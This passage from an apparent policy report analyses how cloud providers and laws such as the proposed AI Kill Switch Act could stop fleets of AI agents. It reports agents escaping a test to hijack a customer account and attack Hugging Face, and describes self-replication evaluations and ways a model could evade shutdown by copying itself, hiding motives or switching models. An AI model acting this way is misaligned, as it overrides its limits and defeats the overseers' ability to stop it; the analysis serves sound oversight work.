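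The rule has not taken effect, and AGORA still lists it as a proposal. The Department of Commerce (2024) based it on two presidential orders, one signed by Donald Trump in January 2021 and the other by Joe Biden in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order after returning to office, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training.

The US has since introduced customer checks through export controls. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that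 linked data centres are counted together.

The rule is a major change in policy, because the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre may also need to know who its customers' customers are, because the rule can cover services sold through an intermediary, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

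The threshold is high for agents. At the rates in the AWS example, 750 accelerators could support 75,000 agents. The rule also depends on where the companies using the computing power are based, not on what they do with it, and it doesn't count the ordinary processors that most sandboxes run on.

### Would checks stop an agent from renting machines?

Identity checks affect an agent only if it needs a new account. An agent working for the software company already has access to a verified account, and if it has permission to start machines, it can start more without another identity check. Checks at sign-up also don't stop an agent from taking over somebody else's account, as happened at Modal.

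The 2024 proposal would have required providers to record the internet addresses from which foreign customers managed their accounts, as part of checking that the same person still controlled them. This might have helped with stolen accounts, since an unfamiliar address might reveal a takeover, but it wouldn't have helped if the agent was running on the customer's own machines.

The checks matter more for an agent that has escaped its operator's control and is trying to run copies of itself elsewhere. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluates this ability. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's parameters out of the developer's systems, installing the copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in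 20 groups and tested five models on them.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups when allowed ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could start machines at cloud providers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models were improving quickly.

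In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said that two newer models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests. It still considered them unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions. Neither set of results covers the models from the July 2026 incident, so both may understate what current agents can do.

Success on separate tasks also doesn't show that an agent could complete the whole sequence. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, its chance of completing all four would be about 13%. But if 20 agents tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%.

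A good identity check could be much more effective than these figures suggest, because a check that stops one copy of a model will probably stop the others too. But it may not keep working, since Heim and colleagues warn that AI is making convincing false documents easier to produce. Even if an agent passes the check, investigators could still have a name and a payment record to follow.

The provider's role as a securer also matters here, because an agent can't install a copy of its model elsewhere if it can't get the parameters out. This protection doesn't exist for open-weight models, whose parameters are already public, so the remaining obstacles are obtaining and keeping machines.

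### Encryption, contracts and the Fourth Amendment

To find out what agents are doing, a provider might have to look inside its customers' machines. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) that a US law requiring this could violate the Constitution.

Lu first notes that AWS, Microsoft and Google already sell encryption and confidential computing. Customers of AWS and Microsoft can keep their own encryption keys, which prevents the provider from reading the stored data. In their contracts, Amazon promises not to access customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft states that it doesn't build back doors into its products. A law that made providers inspect this content would force them to break such promises, and perhaps to write software that defeats their own encryption. Lu argues that forcing them to write such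 software would also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because courts have treated some computer code as speech.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies, so a provider can generally search for its own reasons without a warrant. But if a law requires a provider to search, courts may treat the provider as an agent of the government. Lu compares this with the law on images of child sexual abuse, which requires online platforms to report any they find but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it chose to scan files.

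Lu thinks the 2024 rule would have passed this test, because it required providers to report only training they knew about. A law requiring them to actively monitor agents would be more likely to fail. A provider that monitors customers to enforce its own acceptable-use policy may therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that monitors them because a law requires it.

Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. The same dispute could arise if a cloud provider's software flagged a sandbox and the government wanted to read its contents.

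Usage data has much less protection. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials are not private, because the caller has given them to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of how much computing a customer bought the same way, but to protect encrypted content. The prediction about encrypted content is less certain, because courts haven't settled whether people have a right to privacy in data stored in the cloud, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone doesn't create one.

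Heim and colleagues agree that providers should not read customers' code or data. They answer the privacy objection by arguing that targeted metadata, such as the number of chips, hours and power used, is enough to identify a large training run. The checks would cover only a few large companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. Lu recommends similar limits, so the two sides nearly agree on how to monitor training.

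The reply is less convincing for agents. A provider can tell from chip-hours that someone is training a large model, but not whether 1,000 sandboxes are repairing software or breaking into it. It would learn more from the agents' commands, but Lu thinks the Constitution protects that kind of content. It would also have to monitor many small customers, including individuals. Lu describes a general trade-off between what is easy to measure and what is closely related to risk, and agents make it worse.

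Confidential computing might reduce the conflict. Heim and colleagues hope it will let customers prove a fact about their work, such as which safety test they ran, without revealing anything else. A customer might similarly prove that its sandboxes run an approved harness with fixed limits on network access. The proof would show that the limits were in place when the agents started, but not that the agents used their remaining access harmlessly.

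### Own hardware, small providers and other countries

These checks do not apply in the same way when a customer owns its machines. Heim and colleagues note that a large developer with its own data centres would be checking its own work. A similar problem arises when a provider has a close financial partnership with a developer, as Amazon has with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

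Those measures make sense for a company with 60,000 accelerators, but a fleet of agents can run on far fewer. At the rates in the AWS example, one server with eight accelerators could run an open-weight model for 800 agents. If the agents' sandboxes also ran on the owner's computers, no cloud provider would be involved. The internet provider could still cut off the connection, but it would know even less about the agents than a cloud provider would.

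Heim and colleagues limit their scheme to providers with enough chips for the most advanced models, because extra duties could drive smaller companies out of the market. This exemption does little harm for training, since very large runs need more chips than a small provider has. But a small provider can host thousands of agent sandboxes, so if only the largest providers checked their customers, someone with a harmful fleet of agents could rent from a smaller one.

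Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, risky projects may move to places with weaker oversight. They propose international standards, perhaps through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Another option is a club of countries that must adopt the checks to get access to advanced chips. Privacy law complicates both options. European courts have twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States, so Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government.

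The November 2026 rule uses chip exports in a similar way, though the US imposed it without an international agreement. It gives the US influence over data centres abroad that need American chips, but much less over a foreign company that rents out ordinary processors for sandboxes. A government could likewise enforce an order to shut down a fleet of agents only against companies within its reach.

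To move a fleet of agents, the customer still needs accounts with another provider, copies of the agents' files and software that works there. If the agents use a commercial model, they will still depend on whoever serves it.

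## Shutdown laws and incident guidance, and what they ask of cloud providers

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, members of the US Congress proposed several laws on stopping AI systems. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the attack. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the attack. This may be why the bill fits the incident poorly.

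### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill applies to companies that operate a covered AI system, or a larger system that contains one, and offer the AI system to others through a programming interface or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Companies that operate or offer such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

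The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would run the scheme through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing inference, reducing the system's computing power, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes some of these as mandatory, but the bill lets DHS decide whether to require them.

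DHS could order a company to act once it had determined, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these "covered incidents" had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
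- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own parameters.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu notes that DHS would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

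A company that violated an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. The smallest company covered by the bill would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so ignoring an order could cost it up to 15 times what it earned by keeping the system running.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to decide, and if it didn't reply, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken one could keep a service offline for a week before DHS ruled on the request. By comparison, Google's mistaken suspension of Railway disrupted that company's services for about eight hours.

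The bill also lets companies wait up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. DHS would therefore usually have to learn about an emergency from its own monitoring, a victim or an informal call from the developer.

### Could the government order a cloud provider to act?

A company that only rents out machines doesn't meet the bill's conditions, because it neither operates the AI system nor offers it to anyone. A cloud provider that serves models probably could receive an order. AWS, for example, runs models and sells their output through Bedrock, so it would be covered for any sufficiently expensive model that earned it $500 million a year. Even this is uncertain, because the bill refers to stopping inference for a technology "of such covered entity", and AWS could argue that a model developed by Anthropic isn't its own.

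| Where the agents' model runs | Who could receive an order | What the order would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own service | The developer, if it meets the thresholds | Sandboxes and any programs already started in them |
| On a cloud provider's model service | Probably the cloud provider, if it meets the thresholds; the developer for its own service | Sandboxes, including those at other providers |
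| On rented chips, as an open-weight model that the customer runs for itself | Nobody | Everything |
| On a developer's research systems, before release | Unclear | Possibly everything |

Suppose the software company's 5,000 agents use Claude on Anthropic's service and run their code in sandboxes at AWS. After a covered incident, DHS could order Anthropic to suspend the company's account, and the agents would get no further model output. But if an agent had already started a program that was copying a hospital's database, the bill would not let DHS order AWS to stop it. AWS could still stop the program under its own terms.

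The July incident shows two more gaps in the bill. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't offer to outsiders and earned no revenue from, so the bill wouldn't cover that model if DHS applied the conditions to each model separately. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) contrasts this exclusion with the Hugging Face breach.

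DHS could reply that agents on another company's servers are no longer in a test. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". This exclusion might not apply to OpenAI's September incident, which happened during training, but that model was also unreleased.

DHS could change some of this without returning to Congress, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. It could lower the thresholds or try to include companies that host AI systems for others. A court might reject a rule covering companies that only rent out machines.

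The bill would let DHS subpoena testimony and documents from any cloud provider, because it doesn't limit subpoenas to covered companies. Investigators could ask a provider which account had rented a sandbox and when, although privacy law might protect what the customer stored in it.

### California's attempt to include computing clusters

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required cloud providers to be able to shut down customers' models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

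Most of SB 1047 concerned developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, but one section applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. The cluster had to have fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is somewhere between 25,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on how the operations are counted. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

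- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check each time the customer used that much computing power;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the cluster, with dates and times;
- keep records of these measures for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request;
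- be able to promptly shut down all resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control.

The customer checks resemble those in the federal know-your-customer rule proposed in January 2024, but SB 1047 would have applied them to Americans too, and only to very large customers. Operators could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations.

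The last duty is the closest any of these bills comes to an off-switch held by the cloud provider. It required the operator to be able to shut a customer down, but the section didn't specify when the operator had to do so or authorise an official to order a shutdown.

It also wouldn't have applied to most fleets of agents. In the AWS example, 5,000 agents use about 50 accelerators, far fewer than a customer needs to train a covered model. And a sandbox that gets its instructions from a model elsewhere doesn't "train or operate" a model, so the duty might not have covered the machines where agents run their commands.

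Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost instead of by where people used them, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. That criticism applies even more to agents, whose risk depends heavily on their permissions and numbers. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, does not give cluster operators duties like those in SB 1047.

### The other bills in Congress

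The AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by the Republican senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy wants developers, not the federal government, to decide when to use the switch. This avoids giving officials power over private companies, but it wouldn't help if a developer misjudged an alert, as OpenAI's staff appear to have done on 27 June.

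The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidelines for organisations that use agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the guidelines would explain how to track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and judge whether that falls within accepted uses. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary.

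This bill is the most relevant of the three to what cloud providers already sell, since their identity systems do much of this tracking. It wouldn't require providers to stop any agents, but if NIST set a common standard, customers might find it easier to trace an agent across AWS, Microsoft and Google.

The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on audits of AI developers, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would let the government act before an incident. It also refers to development, so it seems better suited to an unreleased model like the one in July.

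| Bill | Companies or organisations it is aimed at | Who decides on a stop | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that operate and sell the largest AI systems | The company, or DHS after a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models | The developer, in the Senate version | Fast passage blocked in the Senate on 16 September; a House bill of the same name introduced on 24 September |
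| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations that use agents | The organisation | Introduced in the House on 15 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Large AI developers | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Introduced in summer 2026 |

Kennedy had asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* gives the dates when the House bills on emergency buttons and rogue AI were introduced.

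The AI Kill Switch Act had at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democrats' caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January, Broadband Breakfast reports. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

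Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects them to press for AI safety laws, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because a Republican president can veto what they pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), suggest that the states may act sooner.

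In the meantime, the federal government has voluntary guidance on agent incidents, which NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published in October 2026. It also has older powers such as export controls. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. But these controls restrict who may receive a technology and aren't designed to stop a runaway system inside the US.

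### Powers over hosting companies in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw it from the market. National authorities can order similar measures for AI systems that present a risk. These powers apply to companies that develop, sell, import or use AI systems, but the Act has no separate category for a company that hosts someone else's agents.

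A more general EU regulation on product safety, which also applies to AI systems, lets an authority require internet companies to restrict access to the website or app through which people reach a product. The authority can do this only if the product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. This power might let it take a dangerous agent service offline, but it is less suited to a fleet of sandboxes, because sandboxes carry out commands and usually have no website for users to visit.

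The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report significant incidents, and it lets national authorities give them binding instructions. But these duties concern the security of the providers' own services. If a customer's agents attacked another company from AWS machines that were working normally, that might not count as an incident at AWS under the directive.

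The UK has no law specifically on shutting down AI systems. Its existing cybersecurity regulations cover cloud services in much the same way as the EU's. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let ministers direct regulated companies to act when national security is at risk. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced earlier that year, would let courts order the suspension of internet addresses used for serious crime. Neither bill was written for AI, but either could be more useful against a harmful fleet of agents than a law limited to developers, because a hosting or internet company could carry out the order without the developer's help.

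### Why give governments this power?

Supporters argue that public safety shouldn't depend on developers' goodwill. According to a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another supporter argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will be able to release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that a legal requirement would let customers rely on controls they can verify rather than on vendors' claims.

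OpenAI built Control Room without a law requiring it and paused training after both the July and September incidents. An emergency order would matter most if a developer knew its agents were causing harm and refused to stop, perhaps because a competitor was catching up. None of the incidents described so far clearly fits that case. In July, OpenAI's staff were slow to understand what was happening, and DHS would probably have known even less.

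Requiring companies to maintain a working shutdown switch could therefore be more useful than having the power to order them to use it. A company that had to be ready for an inspection would need a list of where each model was running. OpenAI didn't have a complete list in July, when it overlooked a checkpoint.

A shutdown could also disrupt innocent customers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned ITPro that workflows built around a model could fail overnight if someone used the switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Guccione expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to rely on one model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. An earlier version of a model could sometimes take over, but it would also keep a dangerous fleet running unless the developer blocked the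 fleet's account first.

### Agents that run somewhere else

The bills also assume that stopping a company's model will stop the agents that use it. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, points out that an agent's harness can switch to another company's model. If OpenAI cut off his connection, he could use Anthropic, then a model hosted by Amazon or Google, then a Chinese one. He says a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agents stop.

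Nguyen is right that refusing one model's output may not end an agent, but he understates what the harness needs. It has to run on someone's computer, and it needs an account and a means of payment for each commercial model it switches to. If the computer is a rented sandbox, the company that rents it out can delete the harness. This is a good reason to give cloud providers a role in an emergency, but the AI Kill Switch Act provides no way to order a company that only rents out sandboxes to delete a harness.

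A model can also resist or avoid being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* lists copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives and disabling the shutdown mechanism as ways it could do this. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as grounds for an order, but the order goes to the company whose controls the model has already defeated. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many. A cloud provider could turn off the machines without relying on the developer's software, but it would have to know which ones.

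### Narrower orders and unclear authority

Narrower shutdowns would do less harm to other customers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could order a developer to suspend a single account or pattern of use. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggested to IT Brew that companies divide their agents into small groups whose access they can revoke separately. An order could then cut off one group and leave the customer's other agents running.

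A narrow order works if investigators have found the right account and the agents have no other way in. Neither was true in July. If DHS had ordered Modal to suspend the account whose container the agents had taken over, the order would have cut off an innocent customer, and the agents would have kept running at OpenAI. A narrow order is still a sensible first step, but officials may have to widen it before they fully understand what is happening.

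It is also unclear who should make that decision. A government order could overrule both an agent's vendor and the customer using it. DHS, the developer, the cloud provider and the customer could each wait for someone else to act. The bill specifies who must obey an order, but it doesn't name anyone at a cloud provider for DHS to call. A standing contact at each large provider would take few resources and would help even if the provider acted voluntarily.

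### Rehearsing a shutdown

Organisations can find some of these problems before an emergency by holding stand-down drills. Homeland Security Newswire recommends that agents pass a drill before they get access to systems, especially in national security and critical infrastructure. It suggests that defence buyers make this a condition of purchase, which wouldn't need a new law.

Few organisations seem ready to shut down AI agents quickly. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells data-security software, so it has an interest in finding security gaps, and an untested method may still work. But the result suggests that many companies would be trying to shut down an agent for the first time during an emergency.

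An ordinary drill starts when someone gives the order to stop, so it doesn't measure how long staff take to notice a problem and decide what to do. In the earlier AWS example, those stages took 40 of the 41 minutes. A company could time them by having a test agent do something harmless but suspicious, such as scanning a decoy server, without warning the staff on duty. A manager who knew about the exercise could keep it from disrupting real work.

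The cloud provider should take part as well. The company could ask the provider to isolate one test machine, then record how long it took to answer, whether it found the right machine and whether a replacement appeared. The company could also check that its emergency contacts work when the provider's website is down, since AWS customers couldn't open a support case during part of the October 2025 outage.

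A drill can also show which services would fail if a developer switched off a model. Guccione advises companies to list the models and providers that their important processes depend on and to prepare a fallback for each. A hospital could turn off its main model for an hour on a quiet night and check whether staff could still schedule operations. If they couldn't, the hospital could fix the problem before DHS or the developer turned the model off.
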